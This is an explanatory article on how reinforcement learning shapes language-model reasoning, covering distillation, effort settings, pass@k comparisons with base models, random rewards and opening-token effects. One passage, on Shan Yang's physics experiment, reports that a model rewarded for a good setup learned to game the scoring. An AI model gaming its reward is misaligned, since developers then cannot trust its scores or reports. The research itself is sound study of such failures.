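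DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no examples of checking or backtracking after pre-training. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports the company's claim that the model developed such strategies by itself. The word "wait" was rare in its reasoning early on and became common only late in training. After about 8,200 steps, DeepSeek raised the limit on each attempt from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and response length and accuracy both jumped. Some attempts had evidently been running out of room, so the jump in accuracy may partly reflect the model finishing more attempts rather than finding new methods.

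In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, the philosopher Toby Ord separates RL's gains on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark into those from better reasoning per token and those from using more tokens. With answers of equal length, RL added 6 percentage points. Chains of thought up to 30 times longer added another 28. Ord concludes that most of the recent progress comes from using more compute on each answer. But RL may still be responsible for part of the 28-point gain, because a model benefits from longer chains of thought only if it can put them to use.

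### Learning long reasoning by imitation

The main evidence against the need for RL came from DeepSeek. The company used R1 to produce about 800,000 training examples, most of them worked solutions, and fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on them without RL. The fine-tuned Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent on the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek also trained the base version of that model with RL for more than 10,000 steps, and that model scored only 47.0 per cent. At this size, fine-tuning on a stronger model's examples worked much better than RL.

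The s1 experiment (Muennighoff et al., 2025) needed far less data. The team picked 1,000 difficult and varied questions, collected a reasoning trace for each from one of Google's Gemini reasoning models, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. Training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors and raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent. The examples probably taught the model to reason at length with knowledge it already had, since so few could hardly have taught it much mathematics.

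Lambert describes a larger effort, OpenThinker3-7B, which reached strong results in maths, code and science through supervised fine-tuning alone, on a public set of 1.2 million examples. Gradually lengthening a model's own attempts is therefore only one way to get long, useful chains of thought.

Defenders of RL reply that something has to produce the text these models imitate. R1 generated its reasoning traces after large-scale RL, and the traces for OpenThinker3-7B came from QwQ-32B, another model trained with RL. Lambert defines distillation for reasoning models as instruction tuning on the outputs of a model that has already had substantial RLVR. On this view, RL uses a lot of compute to discover a way of reasoning once, and other models can then learn it by imitation with much less. This explains why a distilled model can do well without RL of its own. But RL may not be the only possible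 source of such text, since people can also write long solutions, and developers can collect the best of a base model's own attempts.

### Reasoning effort as a setting

Early reasoning models used roughly as many tokens as their training had taught them to. Now users can often choose how long the model works. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released in July 2026, came in three sizes with about five or six effort settings each, according to Raschka. A low setting gives a fast, cheap answer, and a high one lets the model work for much longer.

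Developers can build such settings by imitation. They prepare short and long solutions, attach a different instruction to each kind, and fine-tune the model to follow the instruction. Lambert reports that K2-V2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, has three levels of effort trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. Alibaba's Qwen 3 models have an on-off switch for thinking as well as token budgets. Lambert adds that most laboratories that tried to combine the two modes in one model found it very difficult.

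RL can also teach a model when further thinking is worthwhile. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and every 1,000 tokens incur a penalty of 0.1. Another 1,000-token check then increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. If the penalty is 0.01, a gain of just over one point is enough. A developer could train one model to stop at different points by pairing each effort instruction with a different penalty. Published recipes use related controls. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot gradually raised the maximum length while training Kimi 1.5, and INTELLECT-2 was trained with a small length penalty.

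A third method trains a model to answer well even when its reasoning is cut short. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) samples thinking budgets from a range, cuts off the chain of thought at each budget, and rewards the model for the answer it can give at that point. Ordinary RLVR is the special case in which every attempt gets the full budget. The extra rewards make it easier to tell which stretch of reasoning improved the answer.

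### Thinking for longer than in training

A high effort setting is useful only if the model keeps improving as it thinks. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes two cases that can look the same on a single rising curve. Suppose a developer trains a model on attempts of up to 100,000 tokens. In the first case, accuracy rises with more thinking up to 100,000 tokens and then stops. In the second, it is still rising at a million tokens or more, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) similarly defines extrapolation as performing better with a larger budget than the one used in training.

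Tillman sets the boundary at a level N such that tasks that each use no more than N together account for 99 per cent of the total training compute. This is meant to keep one unusually long training task from affecting the result. Two measurements describe how well a model extrapolates beyond N. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope is the gain beyond N divided by the gain the earlier trend would predict. If accuracy rose by 10 points per doubling before N and rises by 5 after it, the slope is 0.5.

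Tillman thinks that o1 and R1 belonged to the first case, and tests on open models support this for that generation of models. *e3* (2025) gave several open models up to 32,000 tokens per problem on the 2025 AIME, about 1.5 to 2 times their training budgets. Accuracy improved with more tokens at smaller budgets, but hardly at all between 16,000 and 32,000. An ordinary RL run never rewards decisions made beyond its token limit, so the model hasn't practised making them.

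Forcing a model to think for longer does not reliably improve its accuracy, because how it continues also matters. The s1 team invented budget forcing, in which a program replaces the marker that ends a model's thinking with the word "Wait" so that the model carries on. This raised s1's score on the 2024 AIME from 50.0 to 56.7 per cent, but the exam has only 30 problems, so the gain was two problems. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) applied the method up to eight times per problem to versions of a distilled R1 model. Accuracy fell throughout for the version trained with STaR. The version trained to make steadier progress held up better for six extensions and then dipped at eight. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) used RL to learn a special token in place of "Wait", which produced larger gains.

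RL may have an advantage over imitation here. *e3* found that models trained with RL extrapolated better than fine-tuned ones, and attributed much of this to RL lowering the probability of failed attempts, which encourages the model to explore other approaches within the same chain of thought. Supervised fine-tuning only raises the probability of the text it is given, so it doesn't encourage exploration in this way. A distilled model could match its teacher at ordinary lengths and still gain less from thinking for much longer.

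Tillman believes that the leading laboratories began to master compute extrapolation only in the year before November 2026, and perhaps only in some fields. It should be easier in mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can recognise small amounts of progress, than in fields where progress is hard to judge. Tillman expects better management of long contexts and teams of agents to extend it further. Results in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, fit part of this account. The success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks rose steadily with the compute used per task. But these results alone don't show whether the gains continued beyond the training budget, because the developers keep that budget secret.

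*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI safety organisation MIRI, is more cautious. It found diminishing returns, with performance levelling off past some number of tokens for models from every release period it examined. Models trained with a tenth of the compute needed about 25 times more compute when answering to reach the same performance. These findings are compatible with Tillman's definition of extrapolation, which allows for a ceiling. A plateau at 20 times the length of the training attempts would still count as extrapolation, unlike a plateau at that length. Outsiders cannot tell which occurred without knowing how long the training attempts were.

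## Whether the base model could already solve the problems

A model that scores higher after RL may be solving problems it could not solve before, or it may be succeeding more often at problems it already solved occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem, before and after RL. They found very few problems that only the RL models could solve, and many that only the base models could. They concluded that RL, as open developers currently practise it, does not teach a model to reason in new ways. Later experiments support some of their measurements but cast doubt on that conclusion.

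### Hundreds of attempts at each problem

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared four open base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion) with versions that another team had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems, rewarding only correct answers. The six test sets ranged from school word problems to AIME. The models made 128 attempts at each problem in most sets and 1,024 in two sets from American competitions. Yue and colleagues also tested two models that other developers had trained with RL to write programs, and one of their own, trained with RL on geometry problems with pictures. RL for these three models had started from fine-tuned versions, so their tests measured only what RL added after fine-tuning.

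With one attempt per problem, the RL models did better. As the number of attempts grew, the base models improved faster, caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then moved ahead. On Minerva, a test set whose answers are hard to guess, the largest base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its RL version with 128 attempts each. Two stronger RL models, one of them trained with the DAPO method, were up to 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME with one attempt but fell behind with many. The programming and picture tests showed the same pattern.

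Yue and colleagues also ran RL on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to see how the scores change during training. They trained it on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of competition problems, and tested it on those and on 821 others from the collection.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
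| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

In the first 150 steps, the model's accuracy on new problems more than doubled, and its pass@256 fell by less than a point. Over the next 300 steps, its accuracy rose by another 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the new ones. Its pass@256 on the new problems fell by more than 4 points. Most of the drop in pass@256 therefore came while accuracy on new problems was improving only slightly. Five other RL algorithms gave similar results to GRPO. Across all six, pass@256 on the new problems ranged from 67.0 to 69.7, compared with 69.1 for the base model.

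The problems that each model solved at least once also overlapped heavily. Of 30 AIME problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23. Its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues tested whether the base model could also have written the RL model's reasoning by measuring the base model's perplexity on it, which is low when a model predicts a text well. On two AIME problems, the RL model's solutions were among the easier ones for the base model to predict. This is weak evidence because it covers only two problems and because perplexity averages over all the tokens in a solution. If a 1,000-token solution depended on one token to which the base model gave a probability of one in a million, that token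 would raise the perplexity by only about 1.4 per cent.

Distillation had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions stayed well ahead of its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that a stronger teacher can supply new ways of reasoning, whereas RL can reinforce only what a model already samples. But R1 itself learned to reason at length through RL. The comparison therefore shows a limit on what a small model learned from its own attempts, and is weaker evidence of what RL can do for a large one.

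In a talk at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, where the paper was a runner-up for the best paper award, Yue and colleagues extended the result to a model with 72 billion parameters. A preliminary test on Magistral Medium, a near-frontier model trained purely with RL, showed the same pattern. They said their conclusion was about current open-source RL, and suggested that more varied training tasks, better exploration and tool use might overcome the limit.

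### How the curves cross

RL can make a model far more useful and still leave it solving fewer problems than the base model when both get k attempts at each problem and k is large. Suppose a base model has a 1 per cent chance of solving each problem in a test on any one attempt. After RL, it has a 90 per cent chance per attempt on half of the problems and no chance on the others.

| Attempts per problem | Base model solves | RL model solves |
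|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 45% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 50% |
| 69 | 50% | 50% |
| 256 | 92.4% | 50% |

With a 1 per cent chance of solving each problem per attempt, the base model scores 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92 per cent, over 256 attempts. The RL model's score levels off at 50 per cent because it never solves the other half of the problems. Someone who needs one answer would still much prefer the RL model, since it is right 45 times as often on a single attempt.

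Losses at large k can be almost invisible in ordinary use. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Chen Yang, 2026) gives the example of a problem on which the chance of success falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. Accuracy on a single attempt drops by less than a percentage point, but the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts drops from 92 per cent to 2.5 per cent.

The real losses in Chen Yang's data came from a small minority of problems. Before RL, one 1.5-billion-parameter model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. The RL version was ProRL, whose developers report that long training widens the range of problems a model can solve. ProRL solved one of the two problems in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Across the models that Chen Yang studied, RL improved results on hard problems on average, but on 2 to 3 per cent of the problems that the starting model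 could solve, the RL model kept giving the same wrong answer. Most of these problems stayed unsolved even when Chen Yang gave the model up to 4,096 tokens from the beginning of a correct solution.

A likely cause of the losses is that training samples only a few attempts at each problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces them to borderline problems, where a model can settle on a wrong approach before it samples one of its rare correct solutions.

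The total number of problems solved can also fall even when RL makes some problems newly solvable. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through RL and found that the model became able to solve some that it had failed in all of 256 attempts. It stopped solving a larger number, so the overall score fell. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all of eight attempts raised pass@256 on difficult benchmarks above the base model's. Yue and colleagues inferred from a lower total that RL had produced no new solutions. That inference does not always hold, although 256 failures do not prove that a model has no chance of solving a problem.

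Some of the published crossings may also be due to chance. Chen Yang retested four of the RL models that Yue and colleagues had used, on a different set of 1,000 problems. All four fell behind their base models at between 25 and 74 attempts, but for three the difference was small enough to be sampling noise. For the fourth, the difference was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

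The limit on answer length also matters, because an answer that is cut off counts as wrong. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one starting model was cut off in 31 per cent of its attempts and its RL version in 12 per cent, and the RL version stayed ahead at every number of attempts. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, few attempts by either model were cut off, and the RL version clearly fell behind at larger numbers of attempts. Chen Yang tested four pairs of models at this higher limit on 1,060 new competition problems. Two RL models with 1.5 billion parameters fell about 2 points behind their starting model at 128 attempts, while two with 7 billion showed no clear loss.

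Chen Yang also trained one 1.5-billion-parameter base model in several ways and gave each version up to 4,096 attempts at 3,000 new problems. All four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind. A version trained with supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead of the base model throughout. Some RL-trained models therefore do fall behind their base models as the number of attempts grows, but RL does not always have this effect.

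### Right answers from faulty reasoning

A base model that gets one attempt in several hundred right may have guessed. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes a set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers. A base model solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts, but picking one of the 30 answers at random would solve 99.98 per cent of them at least once in just 256. Guessing takes more attempts to succeed on AIME, but it still matters at the 1,024 attempts that Yue and colleagues used.

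Guessing is much less of a problem in programming, where a solution must pass a set of tests. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), a report on a 7-billion-parameter model, compares the gain from RL on math and programming. On AIME, the gain shrank from 8.3 points with eight attempts to 1.2 with 128. On a recent set of programming problems, it was still 5 points with 128 attempts. But guessing cannot fully explain the crossings, because Yue and colleagues also found them in programming.

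Factual questions are a cleaner test of whether RL draws out what a model already knows, because a model usually cannot work out an isolated fact by reasoning. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested models before and after RL on three sets of such questions. The RL models had a large lead with up to 64 attempts per question, but the gap narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256. This suggests that the models had stored many of the facts before RL but rarely produced them, and that RL made the facts easier to recall.

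For mathematics, researchers can grade the reasoning as well as the answer. Yue and colleagues did this by hand for problems that a model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of its attempts. The base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 such problems that it answered correctly on GSM8K, and to five of six on AIME after they removed problems that were easy to guess. Many of the rare successes were therefore genuine, but the checks cover few difficult problems.

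Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, did this on a larger scale. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as successful only if both the chain of thought and the final answer are correct. An 8-billion-parameter language model graded the reasoning, and the researchers checked its reliability by hand. They compared the 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO against its base model. The base model caught up when they graded only the answers, but when they also graded the reasoning, the RL model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

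Wen and colleagues also prove that, in large GRPO groups, rewarding only the final answer makes sound reasoning more likely if it reaches the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. This happens for the same reason that careful attempts became more common in the earlier example. It requires a model that already reasons correctly some of the time, so the proof is also consistent with the view that training elicits abilities the base model already has. The stronger evidence that training widens the range of problems a model can solve is the lead that lasted to 1,024 attempts, but that evidence depends on how well a fairly small model can judge difficult solutions.

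Which problems a base model can solve also depends on how researchers prompt it. In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) gave a small Qwen3 model 192 attempts at hard problems and graded its reasoning. The model solved about 10 per cent of the problems with thinking off and about 50 per cent with thinking on. Versions trained with RL solved between 46 and 60 per cent. RL therefore seems to have added a great deal of ability compared with the base model with thinking off, but little or none compared with the same model with thinking on.

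### When no single step is new

Pass@k can also miss skills that a model already has. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps to solve, and a base model gets each step right 10 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, the model solves the whole problem about once in 10^20 attempts. No practical number of attempts would show that it can already do every step some of the time. If RL raises the success rate to 95 per cent per step, the model solves the problem 36 per cent of the time.

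Since the 20-step problem offers no successes to reward, RL has to improve the individual steps by training on easier problems. To test whether this works, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, invented four systems of calculation whose answers the models could not have memorised. One was a form of addition in which letters stand for base-7 digits. They used GRPO to train Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single operations, then tested them on expressions with two to five operations.

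Before RL, the models failed some of these longer expressions in all of 128 attempts. After RL, they solved 22.6 per cent of those at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60 per cent. Zero successes in 128 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2 per cent, so the models may already have been able to solve a few of these expressions occasionally. A model's accuracy on the whole expression also closely followed the product of its accuracies on the separate steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. After RL, the Llama and Gemma models got noticeably worse at some single operations they had already mastered.

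Wang and colleagues count this as a new ability because the trained model reliably solves problems that it could not solve before in any practical number of attempts. They accept that RL may have added no new knowledge. Yue and colleagues test for whole solutions that the base model never samples, so their test would also show something new on these expressions. This is a new skill if one counts whole solutions, but more reliable use of old skills if one counts single steps.

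### Finishing, reliability and reach

Developers usually report accuracy on a single attempt, which can rise for reasons that have little to do with solving harder problems. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang (2026) compared 20 released RL models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with the models they had started from. The starting models already wrote long chains of thought, and most had learned to do so by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Each model made eight attempts at each problem under several limits on answer length. The main tests were 300 physics problems and MATH-500, a sample of competition problems.

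Shan Yang divides the change in accuracy into three parts:

- Finishing is the change from reaching an answer before the tokens run out.
- Reliability is the change from being right more often once the model has finished.
- Reach is the change from solving problems that the other model could not.

Leaving reach aside, accuracy is the share of attempts that finish multiplied by the share of finished attempts that are right. Suppose a starting model finishes 50 per cent of its attempts and gets 60 per cent of those right, so its accuracy is 30 per cent. After RL, it finishes 90 per cent and gets 70 per cent of those right, so its accuracy is 63 per cent. Of the 33-point gain, 28 points come from finishing more attempts (the 40-point rise times the new success rate of 0.7) and 5 points come from greater reliability on finished attempts (the 10-point rise times the old finishing rate of 0.5).

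For reach, a problem counts as unsolved if a model finishes all eight attempts and gets every one wrong. This is a low bar, because a model with a 5 per cent chance per attempt fails all eight 66 per cent of the time. Some apparent gains are therefore luck, and Shan Yang subtracts the same kind of luck on the other side:

reach = (RL model's accuracy summed over problems the starting model left unsolved − starting model's accuracy summed over problems the RL model left unsolved) / number of problems

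The physics results of four of the models show how much the mixture varies. Each model had about the token limit its developers used in training. The last four columns are in percentage points.

| RL model | Token limit | Attempts finished, before and after RL | Finishing | Reliability | Reach | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2 | 8,000 | 45%, 99% | +20.3 | −2.6 | 0 | +17.8 |
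| DeepMath | 24,000 | 94%, 99% | +2.5 | +5.2 | +0.7 | +8.4 |
| QuestA | 24,000 | 98%, 81% | −3.6 | +5.1 | +0.6 | +2.1 |
| Skywork-32B | 24,000 | 98%, 97% | −0.9 | +4.7 | +1.3 | +5.2 |

With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82 per cent of the change, counting gains and losses alike. The starting models often ran out of tokens at these limits, and an unfinished answer gets no reward, so finishing in time is an easy way for RL to raise the reward. Giving the starting models more tokens had much the same effect as RL. Shan Yang selected problems on which RL models finished more often and scored higher at 4,000 tokens. On these problems, the RL models scored 68 per cent and the starting models 44 per cent. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models' score rose to 80 per cent.

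Sixteen of the 20 RL models had been trained with limits that let the starting model finish at least 93 per cent of its attempts. On physics, reliability rose in all 16, by an average of 3.2 points, while the share of attempts finished hardly changed. To see whether the RL models had learned a missing step, Shan Yang took 40 problems that the starting model solved in one to four of eight attempts and the RL model solved more often. Language models compared right and wrong solutions and identified a decisive step in 26 cases. All 26 steps also appeared in the starting model's attempts. In 17 cases, the step appeared even in its wrong attempts, which failed to carry it through.

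Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of problems, which included harder physics and recent maths competitions. Shan Yang also checked 144 cases in which an RL model had solved a physics problem and its starting model had not. In 121 of these, the RL model had solved the problem within a limit of 16,000 tokens. The starting model solved 87 of those 121 when given 56 more attempts. In another 22, the RL model's advantage disappeared when both models tried again, and in nine, the models' answers differed only in form. That left three cases, and reading the 23 cases outside the 121 added two more, so 5 of the 144, or 3.5 per cent, held up.

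These results are strong evidence that the 20 models gained mostly in finishing and reliability, but they may not apply to RL in general. Physics made up about 1 per cent or less of the RL training data for nearly all the models whose developers disclosed the mix, so the physics tests mainly measure how far training on maths carries over. The starting models had also learned from a model trained with large-scale RL, so the study measures what another round of RL added rather than what RL does for a raw base model.

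The definition of reach also excludes problems that the starting model never solved but on which it ran out of tokens at least once. Shan Yang counts gains on these problems as finishing or reliability. These gains account for about a tenth of the total gain in models with generous training limits and a third in those with tight ones. If these problems counted as unsolved, ProRL v2's reach would be 6.7 points. When given 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved fewer than half of the problems in this group that the RL models got right.

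In a separate experiment, Shan Yang tried to widen the range of problems an 8-billion-parameter model could solve by training it on physics problems it almost never solved. The model had trouble choosing the right physical principle and the effects that matter, so Yang tried five ways of supplying that step, such as putting a hint in the prompt or using a teacher's full solution. Four gave usable results, but none of these clearly beat ordinary RL on new problems. The fifth rewarded a good setup, and the model learned to game the scoring. Repeated training on 60 hard problems raised the success rate on them from 10 to 28 per cent, but made no difference to 293 other hard problems. These runs lasted at most 60 updates, whereas ProRL v2, which produced two of the five genuine physics wins, had trained for 3,000.

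## How much of the gain can be had without reinforcement learning

If RL only makes a model use abilities it already has, a change to the base model that takes less compute should produce much of the same improvement. Researchers have tried meaningless rewards, different ways of sampling, fixed opening words, and replacing a few of the base model's tokens with those of an RL-trained model. On easier maths problems, two well-chosen opening tokens can improve results as much as a full RL run. On hard competition problems they usually achieve less, and the method that came closest to RL in a direct comparison used tokens from an RL-trained model.

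A simple measure makes these attempts comparable:

recovery = (accuracy with the change − base accuracy) / (RL accuracy − base accuracy)

If RL raises accuracy from 50 to 70 per cent and a cheaper method reaches 60, it recovers half of the gain.

### Rewards that carry no information

A model can improve even when its rewards are assigned at random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, almost three quarters of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

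A random reward is as likely to go to a wrong answer as to a right one, so its effects should cancel on average. Clipping, which limits how far a token's probability can move in one round, may upset this balance. With a limit of 20 per cent, a token that starts at a probability of 0.05 gets no further push after reaching 0.06, whereas one that starts at 0.90 can never reach its limit of 1.08. Random updates might therefore favour whatever the model already tends to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes useful reasoning in the style of computer code. Other researchers calculate that this bias is too small to matter. They argue instead that a stronger model writes fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce.

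Another possible explanation is that the models had memorised test problems. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random and incorrect rewards lead Qwen2.5 models to recall stored answers instead of reasoning. The gains also largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, held after the models' release. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) avoided training problems from the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, but the models could still have memorised the test problems.

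Memorisation cannot explain all of the gain, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. The paper compared OLMo 2 at the end of pre-training with the same model after 5 billion tokens of mid-training. Both versions trained on identical stored answers with identical random rewards, in 16 runs each. With answers written by the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later version gained 13.7. With answers written by the earlier version, the average gains were 0.6 and 4.5 points, although one run of the later version rose from 13.5 to 80.0 per cent.

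The averages matter more than that best run because random rewards affect different runs differently, and choosing the best run by its test score uses the correct answers after all. The small averages also make it less surprising that other researchers saw little improvement in OLMo 2.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the model's score on real problems rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, no recorded score was above 23 per cent. The training prompts contained no maths problems, so the successful runs probably reinforced a habit of writing out worked solutions in the required format.

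Yiping Wang and others reported in 2025 that RL on a single maths problem could greatly improve a Qwen2.5-Math model's test score. One problem contains very little mathematics, so here too most of what the model used on the test must have come from earlier training.

### Sampling and steering

Power sampling, which Karan and Du introduced in 2025, requires no training. It aims to draw whole answers in proportion to the model's probability of writing them, raised to a power, typically 4. An answer that the model is twice as likely to write as another becomes 2⁴ = 16 times as likely. Lowering the temperature also favours likely text, but it adjusts one token at a time without accounting for the text that could follow. Since no program can list every possible answer, power sampling repeatedly rewrites part of a draft and accepts or rejects each change by comparing the probabilities of the two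 versions.

Karan and Du reported that power sampling came close to GRPO's accuracy on MATH-500. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, got weaker results with three base models from the Qwen3 and Llama families. Power sampling raised the models' accuracy on MATH-500 by 2.4 to 3.5 points, or 18 to 27 per cent of the gain from RL. It did not help the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solve a wider range of problems. With eight attempts at each of the 500 problems, that model solved 400 with power sampling and 408 with ordinary sampling.

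Power sampling gave no consistent improvement on the harder AIME problems. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 per cent, and the share that ended in repetition roughly doubled to 13.1 per cent. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a method that favours probable text may get stuck in loops when answers are long. Zhang and colleagues limited every response to 8,192 tokens, and a higher limit might have allowed some of the unfinished responses to reach an answer.

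In 2025, Venhoff and others used steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it generates text, to push base models towards moves they could already make, such as backtracking. According to Zhang and colleagues, this work found that RL-trained models mainly learn when to use such moves. If so, inserting the moves at the wrong times should not help much, and Zhang and colleagues later tested a crude version of this prediction.

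### Two opening tokens

Much larger gains came from choosing how an answer begins. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) supplied the first two tokens of a base model's response and let it write the rest. They chose the opening without using the correct answers, from 20 that the model was already likely to produce. With each opening, they sampled 16 answers to each of 30 training problems, then picked the opening whose answers agreed with each other most often.

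For Olmo-3-7B, the best opening was a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". The team compared the model using this opening with a version that the Allen Institute had trained with RL directly from the base model. The first three columns of scores below show the percentage of single attempts that were correct, and the recovery figures are calculated from them.

| Test | Base model | With two opening tokens | RL version | Gain recovered |
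|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 109% |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 81% |
| OlympiadBench | 24.7 | 36.5 | 41.6 | 70% |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8 | 22.7 | 30.0 | 60% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 49% |

On MATH-500, the opening worked slightly better than RL. The base model had solved 94 per cent of those problems at least once in 16 attempts, so it already had much of the ability needed. On the AIME problems, the opening recovered only about half of RL's gain.

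Longer answers explain only part of the improvement from the "Okay" opening. The average response grew from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but some other openings produced responses twice that long and scored lower than the base model with no fixed opening. "Okay" also remained ahead when the researchers cut all responses to the same length.

In a run by Wang and colleagues, RL raised the probability of this opening from 0.14 to 0.65. The RL and base models differed most in their first two tokens. The researchers then combined the two models on MATH-500. Accuracy was 77.7 per cent when the RL model wrote the opening and the base model continued, but 43.7 per cent when the roles were reversed.

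The gain from RL can disappear when the prompt changes. The team's RL version of Olmo-3-32B scored 89.7 per cent on MATH-500 with the prompt used in training, but 54.3 per cent with another ordinary maths prompt. Supplying the opening raised the second score to 92.4 per cent. In this case, RL had mostly taught the model to start well after one particular prompt.

### Turning "chicken" into a reasoning cue

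Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the effect of "okay" in the training data, because the word itself contains no advice about maths. They trained Olmo-3-7B, as it stood before mid-training, on 10 billion tokens of the published mid-training mix. They then repeated the training with every "okay" changed to "chicken" and everything else the same, including the order of the documents.

With the original data, answers beginning with "Chicken" were correct on 2.4 per cent of MATH-500 problems. On one algebra problem, the model began writing about chicken nuggets. With the edited data, the same opening led to careful working, and accuracy rose to 37.2 per cent. In ordinary sentences, the word still referred to a bird or a food. After a full training run on 100 billion tokens, answers beginning with "Chicken" scored 76.9 per cent, compared with 18.2 per cent for a model trained on unedited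 data.

"Okay" kept its effect after the researchers removed it from the mid-training data, because it had already helped the model before that stage. They then placed "Okay" at the start of thousands of short questions to break the link. After that, when the model began a response with "Okay", it usually wrote a new question instead of solving the given one, and accuracy fell to 0.2 per cent.

The same kind of edit works on instructions. After the team replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data, accuracy with the prompt "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6.4 to 16.5 per cent. The same model scored 14.9 per cent with "Think step by step". These experiments show that next-token training can tie a style of reasoning to an arbitrary phrase. RL can then raise a model's scores just by making that phrase more likely.

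### A few hundred later choices

Zhang and colleagues tested how much an opening can help on hard problems alone. They ran Qwen3-4B-Base and a GRPO-trained version of it on all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Each method made 16 attempts at each problem.

Their most successful method ran both models on the same text at each step and compared the next token each model rated most probable. If the two tokens matched, the program sampled a token from the base model. If they differed, it used the RL model's top choice, which happened at only about 4 per cent of positions.

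| Method | Correct on one attempt | Gain recovered | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% | 30.0% |
| Power sampling at selected positions | 9.8% | none | 24.2% |
| Base model with the opening "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% | 35.0% |
| "Alright", then the base model's top choice wherever the models differ | 14.7% | 51% | 36.7% |
| RL model's top choice wherever the models differ | 18.4% | 90.5% | 43.3% |
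| RL model | 19.3% | 100% | 40.0% |

Every response from the combined method also began with "Alright", so its advantage over the opening alone came from later tokens. Those tokens added 5.2 points, more than half of the total gain from RL. Part of that advantage could have come from taking a top choice instead of sampling at random, but using the base model's own top choice at the same kind of position added only 1.5 points over the opening alone (fourth row).

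The borrowed tokens do not follow a simple pattern. In successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, about three quarters of these tokens were ordinary changes of wording. Pause words such as "Wait", opening words and the prefix "Re" together made up less than 3 per cent.

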